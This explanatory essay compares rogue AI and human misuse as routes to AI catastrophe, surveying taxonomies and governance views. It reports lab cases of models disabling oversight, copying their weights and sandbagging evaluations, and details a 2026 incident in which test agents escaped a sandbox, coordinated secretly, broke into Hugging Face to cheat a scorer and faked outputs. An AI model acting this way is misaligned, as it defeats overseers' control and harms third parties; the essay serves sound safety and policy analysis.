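# Rogue AI and human misuse as two accounts of AI catastrophe, and why governance proposals often cover both

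## What do "rogue AI" and "misuse" mean, and how could each lead to catastrophe?

Researchers, companies and governments that fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) describe two main ways it could happen. People could use an AI system to do great harm, for instance by getting its help to make a weapon, or an AI system could itself act against people without anyone being able to stop it. Official statements now often mention both. In July 2026, a scientific panel created by the UN General Assembly published its first findings. The United Nations (2026) quoted the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warned that as AI grows more capable, science cannot guarantee that it won't cause a disaster "either on its own or due to malicious users".

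Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, whether they are criminals, terrorists, companies or governments. A rogue AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and cannot correct or stop, so the harm comes from the system's goals rather than a person's. Most policy texts prefer the phrase "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The underlying fault is misalignment, a mismatch between the system's goals and what the people responsible for it intend.

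Two recent reports describe harmful AI behaviour without assuming that the machine is conscious. It is enough that the system's behaviour keeps steering towards some result that people do not want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the thinking of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, calls a system misaligned when it "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not want, but the term also covers even an instinctive bias that the system picked up in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines abilities such as deception purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

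"Catastrophe" also has a rough threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order, as examples of the scale. An existential risk is the more serious risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's prospects. Humanity could survive but still lose most of its prospects through lock-in, in which harmful values or political conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

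### How misuse could lead to catastrophe

The chain starts with someone who wants to do harm on a large scale. Such people are rare, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, describes one group of them, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Its members released poison on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Chin cites the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Investigators concluded that the sender had both expert skill and a sophisticated laboratory. Few people have both that kind of skill and the wish to do large-scale harm, and the worry about misuse is largely that AI will supply the skill.

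The attacker needs access to a capable model. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so that they can filter the answers and close suspicious accounts. An attacker may try to word requests to get past the filters, which is known as jailbreaking, or may steal the weights. Neither is necessary with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can run such a model offline, where no one can monitor them, and that users can remove its safeguards.

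The model must then give help that makes a difference. Developers try to find out in advance whether it can by running capability evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities such as helping to make a weapon or break into a computer system. In the method Shah and colleagues describe, the developer works out how an attacker might proceed, assembles tasks that stand in for the abilities the attacker would need, and sets the score at which misuse becomes a real possibility. If a model scores below that, the developer can argue that it is not capable enough to be dangerous. That argument became harder to make in 2025. The developers Anthropic and OpenAI put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices towards biological weapons, and a Google DeepMind model triggered the company's own early warning. On one test, an OpenAI model outperformed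 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

It is much less clear how much such knowledge helps a novice in practice. Researchers measure this with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that a model without safeguards helped substantially in one recent study, while earlier studies found little or no effect. The earlier studies had small samples and used models less capable than newer ones. Because the real experiment would be illegal, all of these studies use harmless tasks that resemble it. Some experts maintain that the need for equipment and controlled materials, along with the difficulty of the work, still stops most beginners.

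This disagreement bears on the best-known argument for alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They argue that AI assistants could raise both the number of people with the required skills and the danger by orders of magnitude. Their conclusion follows if only a lack of skill holds people back, but if people also lack materials and laboratory practice, the danger would grow more slowly than the number who know what to do.

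Finally, the attack must reach a great many people. Disease is the standard example because it spreads by itself, and one release can reach the whole world before governments respond. A cyberattack can also do widespread damage, though how much depends on the target.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by those in power. A government would already have the AI system, and could use it to watch and control a population without needing millions of willing officials. Because AI systems do not die, the regime might also survive its leader's death, when many dictatorships have been weak. The feared outcome is lock-in, in which the regime stays in power indefinitely.

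### How a rogue AI could lead to catastrophe

In the rogue AI account, the path to catastrophe starts with a goal that nobody meant to give the system. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing out its goals, and the measure may be a poor stand-in for what they want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the system scored more than it could have by racing properly.

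Training can give an AI the wrong goal even when the measure of success looks sound. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent (a system that acts by itself towards a goal) that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent wasn't dangerous, but it kept its skill while pursuing the wrong goal, which would be worrying in a more powerful system.

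The usual explanation for why a wrong aim would turn a machine against people is that some things are useful for almost any aim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so staying on serves its purpose. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues infer that a system with goals separate from ours would, unlike an oil spill, resist being brought back under control. This argument is about what a capable planner would find useful, and it does not establish how often real systems will behave that way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect power-seeking only "sometimes", where developers do not work against it.

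The system also needs the ability and the opportunity to act. Bengio and colleagues list relevant abilities that include long-range planning, deception, copying itself to other computers and recognising when it is being tested. Opportunity depends on where people use the system. A system with permission to start new cloud computers has many more opportunities than a customer-service chatbot. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company before or without public release, can also provide opportunities, because a model that helps with AI research may be able to reach the weights and safeguards of other models, or its own.

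Then people must fail to notice, or fail to stop it. There is some laboratory evidence on this point:

- Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it afterwards.
- In at least one study a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server.
- Some models have scored lower than usual on capability evaluations when told that a high score would bring restrictions.

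The last result is the most troubling, because developers also use those evaluations to judge the danger of misuse. All three results come from situations that researchers arranged, and Bengio and colleagues add that models in such experiments typically fail in basic ways or get caught. In February 2026 they judged that no system could yet combine the necessary abilities reliably, over long periods and in the real world. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and it describes growing evidence of agents that already violate their instructions.

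The last step, harm at scale, is the vaguest. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover seldom include a physical path to disaster. In these arguments, disaster is the default once a far more capable system with the wrong goals exists. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rogue system might steal money, hire people to do physical work, play governments off against one another or threaten them with weapons. They also describe a slower version in which people hand over one task after another to AI systems that start to misbehave only years later, when taking the work back is no longer practical. Experts disagree about the whole chain of events. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

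### One pandemic, two causes

Either rogue AI or misuse could lead to an engineered pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the misuse case with a short story. A biotechnology company shares a powerful model with approved researchers, and within weeks the model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group has tried for years to create a deadly virus but lacked the expertise. It succeeds with the leaked model. The virus spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions.

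*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 essay by Bengio, supplies the core of the other version. People ask an AI system to fix climate change. Their instructions leave it unclear what counts as harm, humans are the main obstacle to the goal, and the system designs a virus that kills much of the population. Bengio describes this in a single sentence, so the intermediate steps have to come from elsewhere. A system without hands would have to pay people, deceive them or control machines. It would also have to hide the plan from anyone monitoring it. The table compares the two stories.

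| Step | A terrorist group orders it | An AI system sets it off | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | The group wants mass death | People set a harmless goal, and the system's way of reaching it includes mass death | No |
| The capability | A developer builds a model with advanced biological abilities | A developer builds a model with advanced biological abilities | Yes |
| Access | The group obtains a leaked copy | The system already has the connections and permissions it needs | No |
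| Getting past safeguards | The group removes or avoids them | The system conceals what it is doing | In part: safeguards fail, for different reasons |
| Physical work | Members do it with the model's help | Hired or deceived people do it, or machines | In part: both need materials and a laboratory |
| Spread | The disease outruns detection | The disease outruns detection | Yes |
| Response | Health services act too late | Health services act too late | Yes |

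The stories differ most at the start. Police might find the extremist group before it acts, but the climate story has no plotter to find, only engineers who believe their system is doing its job. Chin connects this difference to the timing of safety measures. For a biological attack by people, they can come early, in the model, or late, in pandemic preparation. For a sudden loss of control, they belong mainly before anyone has built the system.

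### Where the vocabulary came from

The terminology has changed, so older texts can mislead readers. By early 2019, analysts commonly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. An accident was any harm from a system that behaved in an unintended way, and the typical example was a self-driving car that misread the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both words direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the machine or the machine failed.

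Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third category, structural risk, to accidents and misuse. A structural risk is harm that comes from competition, incentives or institutions rather than from a single faulty machine or malicious person. By their test, a harm is structural if a change in one person's behaviour would not have made much difference. On one reading of the First World War, for example, railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely,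 which helped to bring on the war even though the trains ran as planned.

In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues divided the field into four, each category picking out a different kind of cause:

- Malicious use has an intentional cause: somebody wants the harm.
- The AI race has an environmental or structural one: rivalry pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems.
- Organisational risks have an accidental one, such as a leak or a weak safety culture of the sort that preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster.
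- Rogue AIs have an internal one: the trouble lies in the system's own goals.

In 2019, "accident" covered AI systems that misbehaved. Four years later, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" used the word for failures caused by careless organisations, and put AI systems with goals of their own in a separate category. It did so on the grounds that many dangerous technologies are subject to malice, rivalry and carelessness, but only AI might develop aims against our interests.

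Neither scheme is standard today. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, use misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They split the old accident category according to whether the system "knows" that it is going against its developer's wishes. An agent that burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake. Ordinary testing is a good defence against mistakes, but a much weaker one against a system that works around the tests. Bengio and colleagues use malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability. Racing and poor organisation no longer have their own categories, and competition appears as a pressure that makes the other dangers worse. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" to mean harm through changes in society, such as lost jobs, while the European Union's AI Act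 uses it to mean risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

### Rogue AI by human choice

None of these schemes clearly covers a person who sets out to create a rogue AI. Bengio discusses this case in his 2023 essay, where he defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. A system can meet this definition whether or not anyone wanted it to behave that way.

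Bengio argues that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon do better, because it could copy itself, pool what all the copies had learned and read far more than any human. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a goal-directed system more intelligent than any person. Unless its goals guaranteed human well-being, that system would be potentially rogue. Bengio concedes that it would not necessarily go rogue, but he replies that nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee, and that a slight mismatch between its goals and human well-being may matter a great deal if the system is much more powerful than people.

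The fastest route from there, he thinks, is a "genocidal" person with the necessary skill and equipment who builds such a system on purpose. The other routes need no ill will:

- An army or a company may give its systems more independence to gain an edge, and a system may then adopt harmful intermediate goals of its own.
- A system may find a way to trigger its own reward directly, which researchers call wireheading, and put keeping the reward coming above everything its makers asked for.
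- Competition may favour the more powerful and independent systems, as people copy whatever works best, until one emerges for which survival is the main goal.

Someone has already made a weak attempt to create a rogue AI deliberately. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned the model into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". It gathered material on nuclear weapons, posted some messages on Twitter and got no further. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the episode as malicious use. They expect that others might release such systems out of resentment, a belief that AI should succeed humanity, or sympathy for machines they think deserve freedom. Bengio and colleagues also say that someone might direct a system to undermine human control, but they describe accidental misalignment as the more common concern.

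ChaosGPT was a case of misuse if we classify cases by who intends the harm, because a person ordered it to do harm. Starting a more capable successor with the same order would also be misuse. If its maker later tried to stop it and could not, the case would be both misuse and a loss of control.

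## Does the line between the two hold up?

Deliberately building a rogue AI counts as both rogue AI and human misuse, but a few cases that fit both categories don't defeat the distinction. The AI researchers David Krueger and Richard Ngo raise more serious objections. Krueger argues that most of the danger fits neither category, and Ngo argues that the two categories are merging. Both objections make the distinction less useful for sorting disasters. They have less force against asking whether a person wanted the harm, because the answer still affects which remedies can work.

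### Reckless people who mean no harm

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, rejects the older pair of terms, in which "accident" covered whatever an AI system did against its makers' wishes. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) He expects most existential risk from AI to arise much as climate change does, from people who know, or should know, that they are doing something dangerous. He writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain. A company that rushes out an unsafe system therefore fits neither term, because "misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm, while "accident" suggests bad luck and excuses developers who should have known better.

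The law makes finer distinctions, which Krueger listed in a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. The scale starts with intent, which is roughly misuse. Next come oblique intent, where someone knows that harm will follow as a side effect; recklessness, where they know it might; and negligence, where they should have known. Last is accident, where nobody could have expected them to foresee the harm. The accident-or-misuse division covers only the two ends of this scale, and most of what Krueger fears lies between them.

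Several readers replied that they did not hear "accident" as an excuse. Rohin Shah pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like a way to let everyone off. Krueger granted that this was a good point but worried that if people only blame developers, they will conclude that developers just need to take more care, and will overlook the incentives that push every developer to take less. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. He also opposed replacing it with "recklessness", because engineers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for somebody else.

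The most practical reply came from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. He wanted a way to say whether the people who switched on an AGI that killed everyone had intended that result. Newcomers assume they had, he wrote, because a malicious person seems realistic and a machine with the wrong goals sounds like science fiction. In his experience, they keep assuming it "even after the first 25 times" he tells them otherwise. Without a separate name for the machine case, they will take every warning to be about bad people.

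This is a good reason to keep two names, though the only evidence for it is Byrnes's own conversations and those of one other commenter, who reported the same misunderstanding. Krueger, who offered no data, had a rival theory that unless a speaker brings in competition and incentives, listeners will imagine either a machine that spontaneously becomes conscious or a dull engineering fault.

Krueger and Byrnes disagreed less on the substance than their argument suggests. Krueger objected mainly to treating the two words as the only options, and Byrnes agreed that they were a poor division of existential risk. Byrnes's own counterexample was a war in which each side orders its AGI to win, even if some bystanders die, and the two systems together kill everyone. Both systems followed orders, and neither side need have been malicious. Krueger replied that no one had intended that outcome either,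 and that because people's intentions are incomplete, it is often unclear whether a system has done what its designers wanted. Krueger considers such cases central, while Byrnes considers them marginal because a machine that seizes power and kills everyone has plainly gone against its makers' wishes. Better vocabulary will not settle this disagreement, because it is about which disasters are likely.

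Clarke and Whittlestone include recklessness without adding a third category by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk. Someone trying to prevent avalanches could try to stop each careless hiker or look at how steep the trails are. Similarly, one can ask how much incentives raised the likelihood of any AI disaster, malicious or not. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk is structural, which counts against Krueger's statement that the "large majority" of it is. His main point still holds, because the incentives need attention however a disaster is classified.

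### Misuse by agents, and the "misaligned coalition"

Krueger objects to what the division leaves out, whereas Ngo (2024) proposed getting rid of it in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he had done at OpenAI. While AI is a tool, a person who misuses it has to do much of the work. Once AI systems are agents, misuse increasingly means telling one to do something by itself. From then on, events may look the same as if the agent had come up with the harmful plan. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubts that the whole subject should be organised around it.

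He gave technical and political reasons. A developer watching for misbehaving models needs much the same tools as one watching for malicious users. Finding a model that behaves well until it detects an opportunity to misbehave is similar to finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and can trigger with the right input. When one AI system sends another a message that leads it to do something bad, the problem resembles a person jailbreaking a model.

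Ngo observed that each category groups together very different dangers. In the case of misuse, fear of terrorists with biological weapons is an argument against releasing open-weight models. But militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and states will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases open models. If states are the main worry, open models might even be desirable, because they help defenders. Rogue AI is just as varied. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one in use throughout a major army.

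Ngo suggests replacing the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to "grab power in illegitimate ways". His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. Either the humans or the AI systems may be in charge, or nobody may know which, but he thinks this usually doesn't matter. He pays more attention to the coalition's size. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading too widely, while those who fear large ones worry about a few actors controlling it. Ngo suspects this difference could come to follow party lines in the United States, and he hopes a shared way of framing both concerns will prevent that.

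The idea is useful when it is unclear who is in command. A criminal group's AI agent might choose the victims, move the money and hire helpers while the group's leader believes he is running things. Investigators could freeze the accounts and cut off the agent's computing power without finding out whether he is right. Similarly, if a dictator depended on an AI system to govern, citizens would have much the same reason to resist whichever of them made the decisions.

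Investigators would still have to ask whether removing the humans would end the threat. Arresting the whole criminal group would stop the fraud if the agent needs the group to pay for servers and give it new tasks. But an agent that can earn money and copy itself would continue the fraud, with nobody left who could call it off. Deleting every copy of a rogue system would end the threat from it, whereas terrorists who lose one model can look for another. People can also respond to a threat of prison or an offer of a deal, and it is uncertain whether anything comparable would work on an AI system. The term "misaligned coalition" doesn't capture these differences, although responders need to know which members could carry on without the others.

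The definition also leaves out some dangers. Someone who wants only to kill as many people as possible, like the "genocidal" person Bengio imagines, is not trying to gain power. A reckless developer doesn't belong to a misaligned coalition, so Ngo's proposal doesn't answer Krueger. Part of the dispute also becomes one about what counts as "illegitimate", since a government that uses AI to entrench itself may do so under laws it wrote.

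### Mixed cases

It helps to consider intent separately from who could stop the harm. The table does this for four cases that combine human malice with a failure of control.

| Case | Who intends the harm? | Who could stop it? | Which remedy applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deliberately releases an uncontrolled agent | The person who releases it | Before release, that person or the model's developer; afterwards, perhaps only the owners of the computers it runs on | Before release, safeguards in the model and criminal law; afterwards, a search for every copy |
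| Thieves steal a model's weights for an attack | The thieves | The developer, until the theft; then the police or the intended victims | Security at the developer, then police work and defences at likely targets |
| An attacker hijacks another person's agent | The attacker, but neither the owner nor the developer | The owner, by switching the agent off | Narrow permissions, monitoring, and training the agent to distrust outsiders' instructions |
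| An insider builds a hidden loyalty into a model | The insider, or whoever the model secretly serves | The developer, if colleagues find the loyalty in time | Limits on who can alter training, outside audits, and tests for hidden behaviour |

A person intends the harm in every row, so all four cases are misuse if intent is the test. Yet an arrest would help much more in some cases than in others. Arresting the thieves before the attack may prevent it, if no one else has a copy of the weights. Arresting the person who released the agent may be too late, because that person can no longer recall it. Arresting an insider leaves the loyalty in the weights, where it will keep affecting the model until somebody finds it and retrains or withdraws the model.

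Hidden loyalty also makes "misalignment" ambiguous, because the people responsible for a system may intend different things. The model does exactly what the insider intended but works against everyone else at the company and the model's users. Engineers looking for the fault would use many of the same methods as they would if the model had picked up a bad goal by chance. Ngo's argument is strongest here, since engineers may be unable to tell from the finished model whether anyone put the goal there.

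### The Hugging Face incident

An intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, showed how hard it can be to tell whether a person is directing an AI agent's attack. The company announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems and reached some datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company referred to an "attacker", said it did not know whether the agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, and informed law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

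Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. Its staff had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. They had deliberately weakened the models' refusals and left off other safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test's answers, and broke in to get them.

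OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training in May, agents that should have worked separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system. Some also found ways onto the internet. One team noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of that system in early July did not realize how significant those signs were. Staff rebuilt the system and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access, and they broke into Hugging Face over the next few days. OpenAI's security monitoring detected the activity on 19 July. By then, agents also had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

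The agents did all this to cheat on a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The aim they gave most often in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most agents already had the answers by then, but they had wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

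A short version of the story has since reached the public debate. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary of research on political messages about AI, describes an OpenAI model escaping its sandbox, hacking others and "engaging in deception". The escape and the hacking match the companies' accounts, but the claim about deception needs a qualification. Agents did try to hide their cheating, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked outputs, though the fakes that investigators saw were all easily noticed trials. The agents mainly tried to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

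Commentators soon disagreed about whether the models had gone rogue. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, quotes one sceptic, Buckley, who objected that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Haggstrom agrees that the models were still trying to score well on OpenAI's test, but rejects Buckley's conclusion because the machine in the classic thought experiment about AI disaster also keeps the objective its makers gave it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* also argues that a system can do what it was told, in some sense, and still be misaligned. Both are right about misalignment, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to break in to get a high score.

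The models are harder to call rogue in the full sense, because people did stop them. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on the day of the alert, and Hugging Face had already contained the activity on its side. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers consider this the first real-world loss of control. That description seems fair for the eleven days from 8 to 19 July, when OpenAI was not directing the agents and did not understand what they were doing. The loss of control ended because people noticed it, and there is no sign that the agents could have resisted a shutdown.

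In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the debate about rogue machines misses the point. She blames the incident on an ordinary company cutting corners, and quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." She thinks the rogue-AI story advertises how capable OpenAI's models are and steers lawmakers towards kill switches, when the incident calls for outside audits of testing, compulsory reporting and liability for harm to third parties.

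OpenAI's own findings give Klonick considerable support. When engineers later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had not applied its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, to these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But Klonick goes too far when she concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The models found flaws that nobody had known about, and their training had rewarded similar cheating. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had a model inclined to break out.

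Krueger had described this kind of case three years earlier. No one wanted the harm, but it followed from a choice whose dangers the company could have foreseen. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, adds that the cause is structural, because competition gives each company little reason to impose safety controls on its own. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the event as both an accident and an attack, which the old division treated as separate categories.

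Lawyers have run into the same gap. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. It suggests that a negligence claim may fit better, because the company chose to disable its safety filters. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether Britain, whose computer misuse law dates from 1990, should make it an offence to release such a system recklessly or negligently. More cases may test these ideas, as *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests.

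Human instructions still affect what such events show. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had also escaped a sandbox (Fortune, 2026). Researchers had told the model to try, so unlike the escape at OpenAI, this one was evidence only of what a model could do, not of what it might do unasked.

The incident supports Ngo on another point, because some of the agents in effect hijacked one another. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it had no authority to do so. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help whether the instructions come from a criminal or from another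 machine. But Ngo also asks who leads the coalition, and here AI agents did, because it had no human members. The police therefore had no hacker to find, and the remedies had to come from within OpenAI.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

OpenAI warned in August that other models, including open ones, would soon be about as capable, and that people might use them deliberately for attacks. More people were soon attacking with AI agents, though mostly by familiar means. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had combined agent software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK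 Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime, and that others gave intruders a foothold from which agents or people could continue.

To a victim, such an attack could look much like the one in July, with software agents rapidly carrying out a long series of actions. Ngo had predicted that misuse would come to mean sending an agent off to act. The resemblance is also a reason for caution with any count of attacks by people using AI. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and, according to Klonick, rightly suspected a frontier laboratory, but its public account described only an unknown "attacker". The source became public when OpenAI came forward.

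In the NCSC's account, however, people chose the purpose. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. The agents in the autumn attacks used no new weaknesses and gave a typical attacker only tools that were already available. If the police caught the people responsible, most of these campaigns would presumably end, because nothing in the NCSC's account suggests that the agents would continue for purposes of their own.

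The remedies differ accordingly. OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in by changing how it ran its own tests. No single company could have prevented the autumn attacks, because anyone can run an open model. Much of the work therefore falls to the likely targets, who need to repair weaknesses they should already know about. The NCSC had given separate advice in August on agents that organisations run themselves. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) summarises that advice as limiting what the agents can reach, monitoring them and keeping the ability to shut them down. A company with that ability could stop its own agent if it started doing things nobody asked for, but only the criminal, or whoever hosts the agent, can switch off a criminal's agent.

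## How do organisations focused on existential risk weigh the two?

The break-in at Hugging Face and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe, so organisations that work on existential risk have to compare disasters that have not happened, and they rank them differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, ranks rogue AI far above every other danger from AI. 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives career advice, also ranks it first, but places the risk of people seizing power close behind. In a large expert survey about the years to 2030, misuse came out slightly ahead.

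This disagreement is partly about how AI will develop, but it also arises because people are answering different questions. For example, the danger most likely to kill a million people by 2030 may not be the one most likely to permanently end humanity's prospects.

### Two kinds of misuse

Organisations focused on existential risk treat mass killing by a small group very differently from seizure of power by a government, a company or insiders, although both count as misuse. A group like Aum Shinrikyo would have to get hold of a capable model and hide from the police, whereas a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company would already have such a model. Terrorists might kill millions, but the survivors could probably rebuild. Someone who seized power would want most people alive and obedient, and these organisations fear lock-in, meaning that such rule could become permanent.

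80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added "AI-enabled power grabs" near the top of that list. Part of the worry is that an insider could build "secret loyalties" into an AI model. An ordinary coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn someone. A plotter could instead rely on secretly loyal AI systems. Once these systems were in use across the economy, the government and the armed forces, they could look for chances to gather power for whoever they served.

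People who worry about such a seizure disagree about who would carry it out. *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post by the person who wrote 80,000 Hours' page on the subject, explains that some fear a deliberate grab for power, while others fear that economic forces will empower a few people without their seeking it. Among those who fear a deliberate grab, some suspect the head of an AI laboratory and others suspect a head of state. The economic version is closer to structural risk than to misuse, because nobody has to intend it.

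War complicates the comparison further. A state that attacks another with AI-designed weapons is deliberately using AI to cause harm, which fits the definition of misuse, but some organisations list war separately. Anyone comparing organisations' rankings therefore has to check how each one classifies war.

### MIRI: loss of control as the default

Barnett and Scher (2025) set out the view of MIRI's governance team in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They name four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in. They call only loss of control the "default" outcome of near-term superintelligence, and they think losing control would probably end in human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities.

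Their reasoning starts from the fact that developers understand little about how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them. The leading companies are still trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and Barnett and Scher think AI could surpass the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s. If such a system had goals that conflicted with ours, people would be trying to restrain something better than they are at planning, persuasion and science. Developers also could not rely on tests to catch the problem in time. MIRI's *Summary* of the argument, which describes the situation in April 2026, points out that a system could fake good behaviour, as some models have already done during tests.

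MIRI has another reason for ranking human seizure of power lower. It argues that a country that won the race to superintelligence would not keep its advantage, because the models would eventually hold the power. By the same reasoning, a would-be dictator would face the same control problem and would probably lose power to the models.

MIRI also worries about misuse. Barnett and Scher expect that openly releasing highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious people, and they doubt that better defences would be enough, because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against. Their definition of misuse includes "incautious" people who cause a catastrophe by accident, so it would cover some of the reckless developers Krueger worries about.

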